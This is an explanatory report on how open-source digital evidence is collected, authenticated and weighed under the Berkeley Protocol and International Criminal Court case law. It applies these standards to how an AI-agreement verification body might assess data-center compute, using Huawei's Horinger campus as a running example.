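# Standards for digital open-source evidence and their use in verifying AI agreements

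## What makes online information usable as evidence

Open-source evidence is publicly available material offered to prove a fact in a formal process, such as a trial, a human-rights inquiry or a check on whether a state is keeping a treaty. It may be a social media video, a satellite photograph, a company filing or a page on a government website. War crimes investigators have come to rely on it because they often start long after the events, cannot enter the country and have no police powers there. Anyone checking an AI agreement from outside would face similar obstacles, and outside estimates of AI data centers' size already rely largely on satellite images and public announcements.

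The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center, defines open-source information as information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. Observing includes reading a site that requires a login, provided that anyone may register. Buying includes paying for satellite images or a subscription database, but not using a service that sells only to police forces. Requesting means applying to a state agency under a freedom-of-information law. Asking a stranger in a chat room what he knows falls outside the definition, even if he answers freely. Hacked and leaked files technically count as open source once they are on the web, because anyone can read them, though law or ethics may bar some uses of them. Open-source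 software, whose code anyone may inspect and change, is unrelated.

Information becomes evidence when someone uses it to establish a fact. Most of what an investigator collects serves only as a lead or as background, so OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center ask investigators not to call everything they find "evidence".

### A notice about a building

Huawei has a large data-center campus in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the construction of the campus in a public directory of AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a local government announced that Building 2 had gone through a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026, and described this as a critical step towards putting the project into operation.

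Suppose an investigator finds a notice on a local government's website announcing that a building is complete. She saves a copy and wants a formal body to rely on it. She needs to know whether her copy matches the original, whether the notice is genuine, whether the building is in fact complete, and how much weight the notice should get. People often use the word "verified" without separating these questions, and a good answer to one can hide the fact that another is unanswered.

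### Is the copy faithful?

A faithful copy matches what the investigator's browser displayed when she saved it and has not been altered since. To detect alterations, investigators use a hash value, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Repeating the calculation on the same file gives the same string, but changing even one comma in the file gives a different one. An investigator who records the hash when she saves a page can therefore show later that the archived file is the one she saved. She cannot use the hash to show that she saved the right page or that anything on it was true, and hashes and timestamps also have technical limits.

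An investigator should also keep a file's metadata, which are data about the file such as when it was created, who uploaded it and sometimes the coordinates of the place. Social-media platforms often strip or replace metadata when they process an upload, so missing metadata alone does not make an image suspicious.

A chain of custody is the dated record of who has held an item and what each of them did to it. *Chain of Custody*, a guide for human-rights documenters by the Public International Law and Policy Group (PILPG), describes the chain as running from collection to courtroom and adds that the record should include each person's purpose in handling the item. Courts may admit an item whose chain is imperfect, but judges tend to put more weight on one whose chain is strong.

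### Is the notice genuine?

An exact copy of a web page can still be a copy of a forgery. The notice is genuine if the local government published it, and checking that depends on its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it reached the person who collected it. If the investigator opened the page on the official site herself, she got it directly from the source. If a contact forwarded her a screenshot, she knows much less, and even a flawless record of how the screenshot was handled afterwards will not show where it came from.

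Investigators can usually trace material reshared online only to the earliest copy they can find. OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center prefer "first copy found online" to "first copy online" because someone may have deleted the original, or shared it by email or in a private group before it appeared publicly.

Authenticity covers both of these concerns. To a lawyer, an item is authentic if it is what its collector claims it is and nobody has altered it since collection. Archivists use the word more narrowly, to mean only that an item has not changed since collection, or that any changes are on record. A forged notice in a well-run archive would be authentic to an archivist but not to a lawyer, so it helps to ask which sense someone means by "authenticated".

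Sometimes the best proof that an item is authentic comes from other evidence. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, for example, had to decide whether radio announcements calling for the apprehension of Tutsis were authentic. According to PILPG, the judges accepted them after an expert testified that people had sought out Tutsis following the broadcasts, and two other witnesses described what happened before and after.

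### Is the building complete?

Now suppose that the copy is faithful and the local government did publish the notice. The building may still be unfinished. Officials make mistakes, and they may have reasons to report progress early. Reliability is the word for whether one can trust what an authentic item states or shows. The *Berkeley Protocol* separates it from authenticity with the example of a filmed speech, where the investigator has to authenticate the video and then, as a separate job, verify what the speaker claims. (Readers who go on to the manual will find the term "veracity" there for the accuracy of a claim. It keeps "reliability" for the ability to perform consistently or as expected.)

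The same campus supplies a real example from three years earlier. Despite its headline, *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, describes a groundbreaking ceremony on October 8, 2023. There is no reason to doubt that the page is genuine. In Epoch AI's timeline, land clearing begins on that date, when the campus has no AI computing capacity, and the first building is listed as operational from June 2025. An investigator who relied on the headline could have archived it correctly, proved where it came from, and still been wrong by more than a year about when the data center began operating.

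The notice about Building 2 has a subtler version of the problem, because it is unclear what a "completion acceptance filing" certifies. Epoch AI assumes that it corresponds to structural completion, since satellite images showed little construction activity by August 18, and allows three more months for installing servers. Building 2 would then go into operation around December 22, 2026. The notice could therefore be accurate, but a reader who concluded from it that AI chips were already running in Building 2 when it appeared would be wrong.

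The main remedy is corroboration, meaning support for a claim from a source that does not depend on the first one. A satellite photograph of a finished roof corroborates the notice because the satellite operator did not get the image from the local government. Epoch AI had already interpreted a June 7, 2026 image as showing Building 2 structurally complete, with some construction equipment still around it. Ten news sites that repeat the notice add no corroboration. This is circular reporting, in which several sources seem to agree but all rely on one.

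Circular confirmation is easy to miss. Epoch AI's December date for Building 2 rests partly on the notice, so using that date to confirm the notice would count the notice twice. The photographs can be checked independently of the notice. Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* shows which buildings on the campus the organisation judges to be running, under construction or not yet begun as of August 18, 2026, and another analyst could examine images from that date and disagree.

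Investigators can also analyse pictures using geolocation and chronolocation. Geolocation means working out where someone took an image or where an object in it stands, for instance by matching roads and rooflines to a map. Chronolocation means working out when someone took an image or when an event occurred, for instance from the length of shadows. If the notice came with a photograph of a new hall, geolocation could show whether the hall was Building 2 or its neighbour, and chronolocation could help show whether the picture was recent.

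People tend to skip these steps with images because an image seems to need no interpreter. *Old Doubts, New Doubts* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, cites a passage from the International Criminal Court stating that such material can to a significant extent "speak for itself". The article reasonably disagrees, since investigators still have to ask who filmed the footage, from what position, and what else supports it. Much online material also reaches investigators second-hand, from people who never considered its use in court.

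### How much should it count?

Weight is how much a decision-maker lets an item count towards a finding. An item can be authentic and reliable and still carry little weight, because its weight depends on the fact it is used to support. The notice is fair evidence that the shell of Building 2 is finished, weak evidence that servers are running there, and no evidence of whose models they run.

An item's weight also depends on the other evidence in the file. OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center describe weight as a holistic judgement that considers whatever supports or contradicts the fact in question. Many courts separate it from admissibility, the earlier question of whether an item may enter the record. International criminal courts generally set a lower bar for admission than some national courts do, so they may admit carelessly collected material but give it much less weight. PILPG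 finds that the factors international tribunals apply include the collector's neutrality, how close in time the material is to the events, and the degree of corroboration.

Corroboration seems to matter a good deal to judges and jurors. *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, a book chapter, draws on interviews with international judges and a mock jury trial. It reports that these fact-finders knew the limits of open-source evidence and therefore stressed the need for corroboration. Interviews and a mock trial show what people say they look for, which may differ from what sways them in a real case.

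### How sure a body must be

Whether an item is weighty enough depends on the finding it supports and the body making that finding. Bodies differ in their standard of proof, which is how sure they must be before they state a finding. International criminal courts usually require proof beyond reasonable doubt, since a conviction can send a person to prison. United Nations commissions of inquiry, which report on abuses but cannot convict anyone, have most commonly required "reasonable grounds to believe". Treaty inspectorates, which check whether states keep their undertakings, share no single formula. How sure an inspectorate needs to be plausibly depends on what it plans to do next. Asking a government to explain a discrepancy requires much less certainty than declaring it in breach.

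So the same notice, supported by one satellite photograph, might convince a commission that Building 2 is finished, while a criminal court might still want a witness. Investigators often cannot know which kind of body will use their material. The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar had to hand its information, including its open-source work, to a new body with a mandate for judicial investigations, and The Gambia relied on the mission's reports in its genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center therefore advise investigators who do not know where a case will go to collect and preserve information in a way that suits the widest range of jurisdictions.

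### What an AI verification body would look for

An AI verification body would check whether the parties to an agreement on AI are keeping it. Much of its interest would be in compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It might want to learn from online data where compute is, how much there is, who uses it and what they have trained with it.

Quantities of compute need a common unit because AI chips differ widely in speed. Analysts often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would have the same peak performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts a chip to H100e by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second (calculations on numbers that take up eight binary digits) by the H100's. Epoch AI uses the same method. It puts the Horinger campus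 at 81,000 H100e, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ such operations per second, which is about two quadrillion per H100e. These peak figures don't show what the chips achieve in practice or how many hours a day anyone uses them.

The other common measure is IT power, the electrical power in megawatts (MW) that a data center's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and lighting. It is useful to outsiders because cooling equipment is visible from above, and Epoch AI uses a model of that equipment in its estimates. The Horinger campus has an estimated 170 MW of IT power, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e.

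Such figures often depend on another claim that also needs checking. For Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%, which is for the whole Horinger New Area, not Huawei's campus specifically. If every rack were full, the same method would give roughly 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000. A verification body that wanted to use the estimate would have to ask the same four questions about the occupancy report as about the Building 2 notice.

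A body can learn more online about where compute is located than about how it is used. VNET, a Chinese data-center company, has a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. The site is easy to see, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its size at 123,000 H100e and 221 MW. It identifies the user only as "possibly" ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. VNET describes the campus as oriented towards large language models and handling training-related requests, but this is an interested party's statement about its own business, and it does not identify any model trained there.

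Ten cases take these questions further. The first two are the main bodies of practice from international justice, the Berkeley Protocol and the case law of the International Criminal Court, because courts and UN inquiries have already had to work out rules for this kind of material. The other eight are issues an AI verification body would face: web pages that change, images used to locate and date a data center, altered or synthetic satellite images, Chinese-language sources that disappear, trade and customs databases, leaked internal documents, the recording of reasoning and confidence, and personal data about AI researchers. When a page vanishes, it is hard to show that a copy is faithful. Satellite images and leaked documents may not be genuine, and a genuine customs database may still contain wrong entries. With personal data, the body must first decide whether it should hold the information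 at all.

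## The Berkeley Protocol

The Berkeley Protocol took more than a decade to produce. In 2009 the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school brought together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists to discuss how digital tools could help expose and document human-rights violations. Investigators increasingly used online material in the following years, but institutions largely improvised their own ways of handling it. Meanwhile, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) was developing guidance for UN commissions of inquiry, and the two organizations began working together. They report more than 150 consultations with experts. They also drew on workshops in Bellagio, Essex and The Hague, and on working groups from OHCHR and the office of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor.

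Lindsay Freeman, Alexa Koenig and Eric Stover of the Center coordinated the work. The editorial committee included several people who had prosecuted cases at international tribunals, and the Protocol is recognisably a lawyers' document. OHCHR and the Center acknowledge that its standards may be stricter than those journalists and human-rights campaigners usually follow.

OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center launched an advance version on December 1, 2020, a date confirmed by the National Academies' webinar announcement, *Advancing Justice with Digital Evidence* (2021). In 2022 they issued the final version, which has 87 pages and is available in six languages. It has the same eight chapters and five annexes as the advance version, and its central chapter, OHCHR's *Investigation Process* (2022), starts on the same page, 53. The structure appears to be the same, although the wording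 may have changed.

The United Nations has revised a similar manual, the *Istanbul protocol* on documenting torture, twice since 1999. There is no sign yet of a revised Berkeley Protocol, although AI-generated images have become much more common since 2020. OHCHR still promotes the Protocol, and on May 25, 2026 it supported a two-hour session for staff of the National Human Rights Commission of Thailand, according to the commission's lecture summary, *สรุปผลการบรรยายแลกเปลี่ยนองค์ความรู้* (2026). The training does not commit the commission to following the Protocol.

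### Searching, and deciding what to collect

The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. The phases form a cycle, since a gap found during analysis often leads to a new search. Investigators may change the order for good reason, but they should document what they do in every phase.

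Under the Berkeley Protocol, online inquiry covers both searching for the answer to a set question and monitoring the same sources over time. For a search, the investigator from earlier, who found a local government's notice about Building 2 at Huawei's Horinger campus, should write down her question, the facts she already has, her assumptions and what she does not know. She should use keywords in every relevant language and script, and record the search engine and terms that led her to the notice. She need not list every result, because OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center consider this unduly burdensome and of little value as proof.

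The Berkeley Protocol suggests deciding in advance what evidence would be incriminating and what would be exonerating. An investigator who suspects that a data center campus houses undeclared AI training should decide before searching what evidence of ordinary cloud computing would look like, and search for that too. She should use several search engines, because results vary with the engine, the device's location and the user's search history.

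If she goes on to monitor the local government's website, she should keep a list of the pages she is watching, noting why she is watching each one, who is responsible for it and how often it is checked. If she uses software to do the checking, she should also record its name and version.

Before saving anything for the file, an investigator makes a preliminary assessment. She asks whether the item is relevant, whether it looks reliable at first sight, whether it is likely to disappear, whether it is safe to download, and what duties she would take on by holding it. These questions partly serve to settle a conflict between two of the Protocol's principles. Data minimisation means collecting only what a stated purpose requires, which protects privacy and keeps the archive manageable, while preservation means not losing material that may matter later. The Protocol generally favours collecting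 item by item over copying in bulk, but allows that bulk collection is sometimes appropriate. If an item seems likely to vanish, the investigator should immediately save the most reliable version she has and look for a better one afterwards.

An AI verification body may find this balance harder to strike than a war crimes team. It could be monitoring a site for years, and the relevance of a routine page about a substation might become clear only after someone has edited it.

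### What to capture

At the point of collection, the Protocol calls for eight things:

1. the web address;
2. the page's HTML source code, the text from which a browser builds the visible page;
3. a capture of the full page, marked with the date and time;
4. embedded media files, such as images and videos, which the investigator extracts separately;
5. embedded metadata, such as the uploader's user identifier and the time of upload;
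6. contextual data, such as comments or the uploader's profile, where they help to explain the item;
7. collection data, meaning the collector's name, the network (IP) address of her machine, any virtual identity she used and a time stamp from an accurate clock;
8. a hash value.

OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center describe all eight as best practice and treat the web address, the source code and the full-page capture as the minimum for providing evidence in court. They add that standards vary with the context, so this is advice, not any particular court's rule. A screenshot or a PDF may be enough for purely internal work, but a PDF is a poor substitute for the original file as evidence because the conversion strips the file's metadata. Investigators should collect items in their native format, or as close to it as they can, and document any conversion.

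The minimum looks weak. An investigator who kept only the address, the source code and a dated screenshot would have no hash and no formal record of who made the copies, so the chain of custody would be incomplete from the start. Computing a hash takes seconds, so a verification body would seem to have little reason to stop at the minimum.

The form annexed to the Protocol is more demanding. It has fields for the start and end of the collection, the software and time service used, a list of the hashes of the collected files, and a hash of that list. If someone altered a saved page and updated its entry to match, the list's hash would change, and anyone who had kept the original hash could detect the change.

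### Keeping it usable

An item that an investigator captures perfectly can still become useless in storage. The Protocol lists six properties, borrowed from archivists, that an item must keep. The table gives hypothetical examples of how her copy of the notice could lose each one.

| Property | Meaning | How the saved notice could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The item is unchanged since collection, or the record shows every change | A colleague crops the screenshot and does not log it |
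| Availability | The item still exists, and the holder may legally access and use it | The publisher's copyright bars its use |
| Identity | Users can refer to it and tell it from other items | Two captures from different weeks share one file name |
| Persistence | Its data are intact and retrievable | Part of a disk fails |
| Renderability | People or machines can open it | No current software reads the format |
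| Understandability | Its intended users can interpret it | Nobody explains what a "completion acceptance filing" is |

To protect authenticity, the investigator keeps an evidentiary copy that nobody alters and makes working copies for analysis. She uses a working copy to translate the notice, enlarge a photograph or change a file's format, and she records each step. The two kinds of copy should be stored on separate systems if possible.

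The Berkeley Protocol repeats the usual advice of IT experts to keep at least three copies, on at least two types of storage, with at least one copy in a different place. Disks decay, so archivists should regularly recompute the hashes of a random sample of files. They also have to move files to newer formats and devices as the old ones become obsolete. They need a deletion policy and a log of what was deleted, who deleted it, when and why, because an unexplained gap can cause trouble in court. This upkeep matters for an AI agreement that lasts decades, because a dispute might depend on a page that an investigator saved ten years earlier.

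### Testing the source, the file and the content

The Protocol splits verification into source analysis, technical analysis and content analysis. Suppose an anonymous account posts a video that, according to its caption, shows server racks arriving at a data center on a particular morning.

Source analysis concerns the person or organisation behind the item. The investigator looks for the earliest copy she can find and checks the account's other posts for signs that its owner lives nearby. She also looks for affiliations and sources of income that might give the owner a motive to mislead. Precise claims are easier to prove or disprove, and texts written at the time of an event tend to be more reliable than later ones. Failure to identify the author does not generally rule the item out, since she may be able to authenticate it in other ways.

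Technical analysis concerns the file. The investigator examines any metadata that survived the upload, including details recorded by the camera, and the source code of the page hosting the video. If she suspects manipulation, she may send the file for forensic examination.

Content analysis examines what a video shows. The investigator compares distinctive features, such as buildings, plants and insignia, with what she knows of the site, and uses geolocation and chronolocation to test the place and time. She checks objective details. If it is raining in the video, for example, weather records should show rain at the claimed place and time. She also asks whether the clip is complete and internally consistent, and whether outside information supports it. The Berkeley Protocol cautions against amateur attempts to identify people from their faces or gait, because this requires forensic expertise.

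She is then supposed to compare the three analyses for consistency. The Protocol has no formula for this, so if the video's content fits the site perfectly but its source is a week-old account with no history, she has to judge how far to trust it.

The Protocol allows verification that relies only on open sources. Pérez de Acha (2026), an investigative reporter who used to teach open-source methods at Berkeley, disagrees in *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*. She treats open-source findings as leads that still need confirmation. For example, in 2017 Bellingcat, a collective of online investigators, located an execution site from social media videos and satellite images. The images seemed to show blood stains on the ground where the killings took place. She would want a witness who was present, or someone who had analysed the stains, to confirm that they were blood.

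Data centers raise the same problem. A satellite image can show rows of cooling units on a roof, but it takes a person or device inside the building to establish which chips they cool. Her rule would suit any body with the right to send inspectors. A body without that right could not always follow it, and would at least have to state that its finding rests on remote evidence alone.

### Analysis and reporting

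In the last phase, the investigator interprets what she has collected. An AI verification body could directly use some of the techniques the Protocol describes, such as comparing images, placing objects on a map, and actor mapping, which traces the relationships and channels of influence among people or organisations. For example, the body could use actor mapping to work out which companies own, lease and operate a campus. Other techniques, such as looking for patterns across crimes, would need adapting.

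Under the Berkeley Protocol, a written report should contain six things: the investigation's objectives, its methods, the activities that mattered to the findings, the underlying data and their quality, the gaps or uncertainties, and the results with any recommendations. Investigators may leave one out only if they can justify it, for example to keep a technique confidential. They should describe their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work. They must also include exculpatory information, explain any redactions and use neutral language. The Berkeley Protocol recommends peer review where confidentiality allows it.

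The Protocol requires a report to distinguish public material from restricted material, and both from the investigators' own judgement. This is one of its most useful rules for estimates of compute. Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger campus combines satellite photographs, a reported occupancy rate and Epoch's own inference about when Building 2 will start operating. A reader who could not tell these apart might think the inferred date had been announced.

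The Protocol requires investigators to disclose uncertainties and avoid overstating their conclusions, but its chapters on investigation and reporting do not set a scale of confidence, such as agreed terms or percentages. Two teams could follow every reporting rule and look at the same evidence about Building 2, yet one could write "complete" and the other "probably complete". A body that compares many sites over many years would need a shared scale.

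### No tools and no enforcement

OHCHR and the Center deliberately did not recommend or require any particular software in the Protocol, because tools and platforms change faster than principles. That choice has held up well. On hashes, for instance, they tell investigators to use whichever type the current standard favours. The drawback is that two teams can both comply while using software that captures the same page differently.

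An annex to the Protocol lists questions to ask about a new tool, such as who owns and funds it, whether anyone has audited it independently and where it stores data. The list has a general question about functionality but no test of whether the tool copies pages accurately. If a verification body's member states distrust each other, they would probably have to agree on such a test.

Nobody certifies that investigations follow the Protocol or penalises those that don't. The incentive to follow it comes from later readers, mainly judges, who may give less weight to careless work. Renshaw and Chaplin (2020), in a commentary for the law firm Leigh Day, suggested that if investigators followed the recommendations, courts could admit all their pictures and videos. That seems too hopeful, because even a perfectly handled video can be irrelevant or legally privileged. OHCHR and the Center claim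 only that appropriate handling makes it much more likely that prosecutors and counsel can use the material.

It is hard to judge from outside how much people use the Berkeley Protocol. *The Berkeley Protocol as a New Guide for Strengthening Digital Investigation Methods* (2022), a summary by the research firm NSI of a talk by Koenig and Freeman, lists investigations in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. In Myanmar, investigators used Twitter and Facebook to establish timelines of crimes. Koenig and Freeman helped to write the Protocol, and their list does not show whether it improved any of these investigations. *Closing cases with open-source* (White, 2023) proposes a standing investigative mechanism to help international investigations use material posted by ordinary people, which suggests that a manual alone has not met the need.

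A lone investigator would struggle to follow the Protocol, because separate storage systems, retention policies and peer review all require colleagues and a budget. Burns's blog post *Ukraine, Sudan, Syria, Yemen, America*, which recommends the Protocol among other resources, stresses that organisations should use such documents to build the structures they need, and that individuals should not try to implement them alone.

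### A manual written for courts

The Protocol was written to help investigate atrocities and other violations of international law, and the main criticisms of it concern how useful it is to people doing other work. Pérez de Acha considers it rigorous and necessary for war crimes work but of little use to journalists, who she thinks would barely understand its language. She would drop the formal rules on data minimisation for journalists, because they choose what to gather by its relevance to the story. She also thinks it is unreasonable to demand a formal chain of custody from someone on a deadline, and expects this to produce "compliance theater". In her view, reporters should still archive carefully, but to a different standard.

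OHCHR and the Center describe their approach as flexible and expect investigators to adapt it to their own mandates, powers and resources. Koenig (2024), in *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, accepts that the professions differ. Journalists often may not misrepresent who they are, for example, while human-rights researchers may use false personas online to protect themselves and others. Koenig still thinks the Protocol and similar guidelines have clarified what the professions share. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, since Pérez de Acha endorses most of the principles and taught her course at Berkeley with Koenig.

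An AI verification body would face some of the demands of both a newsroom and a court. It might have to decide within days whether to challenge a government, and it might also have to defend that decision years later. Short deadlines justify incomplete records less than they used to, because software can record much of the collection data automatically, and the Protocol accepts automated records as long as someone can explain them in court.

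Crawford-Holland, Smith and Williams (2025), in *Law's capture of human rights focused open-source investigation*, make the more fundamental objection that the spread of such manuals, which they call "protocolisation", puts lawyers in charge of a practice that was supposed to let ordinary people document what happens to them. They grant that the Protocol defines accountability broadly enough to include processes outside the courts. But they argue that its methods still prepare investigators for a trial, teaching them to look for the harms that law recognises, with an identifiable victim and perpetrator. Investigators therefore overlook slow harms such as poverty. They also overlook the wishes of the people in the footage, because consulting them is not one of the six phases.

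The Protocol partly addresses this. Its ethical principles include dignity and inclusivity, and its planning stage includes an assessment of which groups are missing from online material, for instance because women in some places share a male relative's phone. Crawford-Holland and colleagues criticize this sort of provision as assimilation, because it brings more perspectives into a plan that professionals have already drawn up. They want investigators and affected people to agree on the purpose together.

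Their point about victims applies less to an AI agreement, where the subject is usually a building or a company, but their point about law applies rather well. Investigators who plan their work around a legal text tend to collect what the text makes relevant. If an agreement limited only large data centers, a team that followed its plan might miss signs that a developer had spread a training run across many small ones.

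Crawford-Holland and colleagues also give an example that casts doubt on the hope that shared methods will settle disputes. After an explosion outside the al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City on October 17, 2023, Human Rights Watch, the research group Forensic Architecture, several large news organisations and various state agencies investigated remotely, using video, satellite imagery and sound. Some concluded that an Israeli attack was responsible and others that a rocket from Gaza had misfired. Crawford-Holland and colleagues do not say which of the investigators, if any, followed the Protocol. Better records would not necessarily have brought the investigators closer to agreement, but they would have made it easier for an outsider to find the step at which the investigations diverged.

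## How the International Criminal Court weighs digital evidence

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Many investigators who follow the Berkeley Protocol hope that the court's prosecutors will use their material, but its judges have no duty to apply the Protocol or any other technical standard. The judges decide for themselves what a video or message proves, usually only at the end of the trial.

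### Few rules, applied late

Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the Court, allows judges to rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence, taking into account, among other things, its probative value (how much it helps to prove a fact). Rule 63(2) of the Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence lets them "assess freely all evidence". Quick points out in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* that the Court has no general authentication test and no chain-of-custody rule. US federal courts, by contrast, require the party offering an item to show that it is what that party claims, and according to Quick they routinely ask for hashes and custody testimony when the item is digital.

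The main ground for excluding evidence is Article 69(7), which covers material obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognised human rights. It concerns only how the material was collected, so it would not apply if an investigator lawfully downloaded a video and then overwrote half of it by mistake.

Trial chambers used to decide whether to admit an item soon after a party submitted it, and left only its weight for the end. From about 2016, chambers began to defer both questions to the final deliberations, which lawyers call the "submission approach" (Heinze 2025, *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*). In January 2024, for example, the defence of Alfred Yekatom, a militia leader from the Central African Republic, disputed the reliability of one exhibit. The judges noted the objection and said that they would assess it during their deliberations (ICC 2024). They delivered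 their judgment eighteen months later. An item that the judges have "recognised as formally submitted" has therefore passed no test of authenticity or reliability, although commentators sometimes describe such items as admitted.

Judge Henderson objected to the practice in the earlier case against Laurent Gbagbo and Charles Blé Goudé of Côte d'Ivoire. He wrote that there had been "absolutely no filter" on what the parties could put into the record, and that documents of doubtful authenticity had flooded it. Heinze thinks the objection has merit but notes that doubts about authenticity often clear up only when further evidence arrives. For example, a judge who had to rule on the notice about Building 2 at Horinger by itself might exclude it, then see a satellite photograph a month later that made it credible.

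An AI verification body could not defer its rulings on evidence as easily as the Court can, because it would issue no final judgment. It would need at least a provisional view of the evidence each time it questioned a government or requested an inspection.

### Three cases about videos

The Court's judges were slow to address social media evidence. In *Bemba et al.*, a witness-tampering case, the prosecution relied on four photographs from Facebook. According to Heinze, the chamber did not discuss them in either its decision on documentary evidence or its final judgment. International Law Blog's *Has the Time Come for the International Criminal Court to Rule* (2021) likewise describes the judges as managing to avoid the issue.

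Open-source material first played a central part in the 2016 case against Ahmad Al Mahdi, who helped destroy historic monuments in Mali. The chamber accepted heavily corroborated material, including video of the destruction, without asking for forensic certification. Quick finds this defensible on the facts but worries about it as a precedent. It is a weak precedent, though, because Al Mahdi pleaded guilty, so nobody contested the videos.

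In 2017 the Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli. The warrant relied largely on seven videos, posted on Facebook and other platforms, that appeared to show his involvement in unlawful killings. A second warrant followed in 2018. The warrants showed that online video can start a case. This is a modest result, because judges issuing a warrant need only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, and they decide without hearing from the suspect. Al-Werfalli died before appearing in court.

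The first serious challenge to digital evidence came in the case of Al Hassan, about the Islamist occupation of Timbuktu in Mali, which was decided in 2024. The defence disputed the authenticity and integrity of several videos that nobody had formally authenticated. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) summarises why the chamber relied on them anyway. A witness recognised some of the places where the videos were filmed, and a geolocation expert independently identified the same likely locations. A second expert used the metadata to work out when the files had last been modified. Other, authenticated videos showed similar scenes.

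None of these would have been enough alone. Metadata of that kind show when a file changed, which may be long after someone filmed the event, and a forger can choose a real location. The argument for the videos' authenticity was that a fabrication was unlikely to fit all four. The judges put this reasoning in a footnote, so a party to a later case could easily miss it.

A video that judges accept as genuine may still prove little about the accused. One ICC judge told McDermott and colleagues that footage of a flogging in the Timbuktu market made the beating clear but not who carried it out.

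National courts have reasoned in a similar way. Opinio Juris reports a Dutch war crimes appeal in which a police investigator testified that the videos appeared on YouTube on the day of the incidents or shortly after, which left little time to manipulate them. He had also searched for earlier versions and found none. The court accepted the videos as sufficiently reliable. Relying on upload time made sense for older footage, but it is weaker evidence now that anyone can generate a video from a text prompt.

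### Facebook messages and phone records

On July 24, 2025, Trial Chamber V convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, former leaders of the Anti-Balaka militia, of war crimes and crimes against humanity committed during a campaign against Muslims in the Central African Republic. It sentenced Yekatom to 15 years in prison and Ngaïssona to 12. The judgment is about 1,600 pages long and draws on nearly 20,000 exhibits and 174 witnesses.

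According to Irving and Rewald's *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*, the record included about 943 items of Facebook evidence and 104 items of call data. The Facebook items included private messages and screenshots of posts, and the prosecution obtained material from the company through the Irish authorities. Much of the Facebook evidence was therefore never open-source information. The Chamber's cautions apply at least as strongly to posts that an investigator copies from the open web, because no company records support them.

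The defence argued that the Chamber should presume every Facebook message to be misinformation until someone proved otherwise. The Chamber refused and said it would assess the material case by case. But it held that such material has little probative value without a statement from someone who wrote the post, took part in the exchange or otherwise knows about its contents. Facebook material alone, even with the company's own data on the account, does not prove who wrote a message.

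The Chamber also held that an IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet, does not prove where the user was. This is technically sound, because a mobile network may route traffic through another city and some services deliberately hide a user's real address. So if an account in the name of a Huawei engineer posted that a model was being trained at Horinger, the name would not prove that he wrote the post, and a login from a Hohhot IP address would not prove that he was in Hohhot.

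The Chamber saw no reason to doubt that the items matched what the authorities had received from Facebook, and it dismissed "mere submissions" of tampering as speculative.

It was more generous to call data records. These are the logs in which a phone company notes which number contacted which, at what time and through which mast. The Chamber held that judges can generally presume them reliable, for four reasons:

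- companies produce them automatically in the ordinary course of business;
- people with the necessary expertise oversee their collection;
- nobody can alter the records in their raw form;
- accurate records are in the network's own interest.

A party can rebut the presumption by showing specific irregularities in how the records were collected, stored, formatted or transmitted. A hearing transcript from February 2024 contains roughly this kind of objection (ICC, 2024). Defence counsel questioned an expert, Mr Brown, about a record that he did not believe to be "a normal CDR". He thought it might show money transfers or some other transaction.

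Even reliable call records show only that two numbers were in contact, not who held either phone or whether two particular people spoke. Analysts compile these records into tables that show the sequence of calls, and the tables can contain errors of their own. The Leiden Guidelines' *Call Data Records*, part of a set of guidelines on digital evidence whose development Irving and Rewald led, advises that the reliability of these tables depends on the authenticity of the underlying records and that expert witnesses must prove it.

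The Chamber considered a collection of Ngaïssona's Yahoo emails, some of which had wrong time stamps and inconsistent formatting. Live witnesses had authenticated only some of the emails in the collection. The judges found no pattern of errors that affected the reliability of the whole collection, and they weighed the emails together with the testimony about them.

Commentators disagree about how much the judgment settles. Heinze calls its treatment of Facebook evidence a milestone and expects later trials to use it as a model, while McDermott and colleagues say it touched on the subject only briefly. The defence asked for more time to prepare its appeal, and one trial chamber's rulings do not bind another. In a second 2025 judgment, in the Darfur case against Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, the judges declined to rely on a Facebook expert because the material put to him in cross-examination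 had not been properly introduced.

### What twelve judges said

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges, eleven sitting and one recently retired, between October 2022 and March 2025. The Court normally has 18 judges, so this is a large share of a small group, though those who agreed to talk may have been more interested in the subject than the others. They were asked about "user-generated evidence", which means information that ordinary people record on their own devices. It overlaps with open-source evidence but also includes material such as a video that police find on a seized phone.

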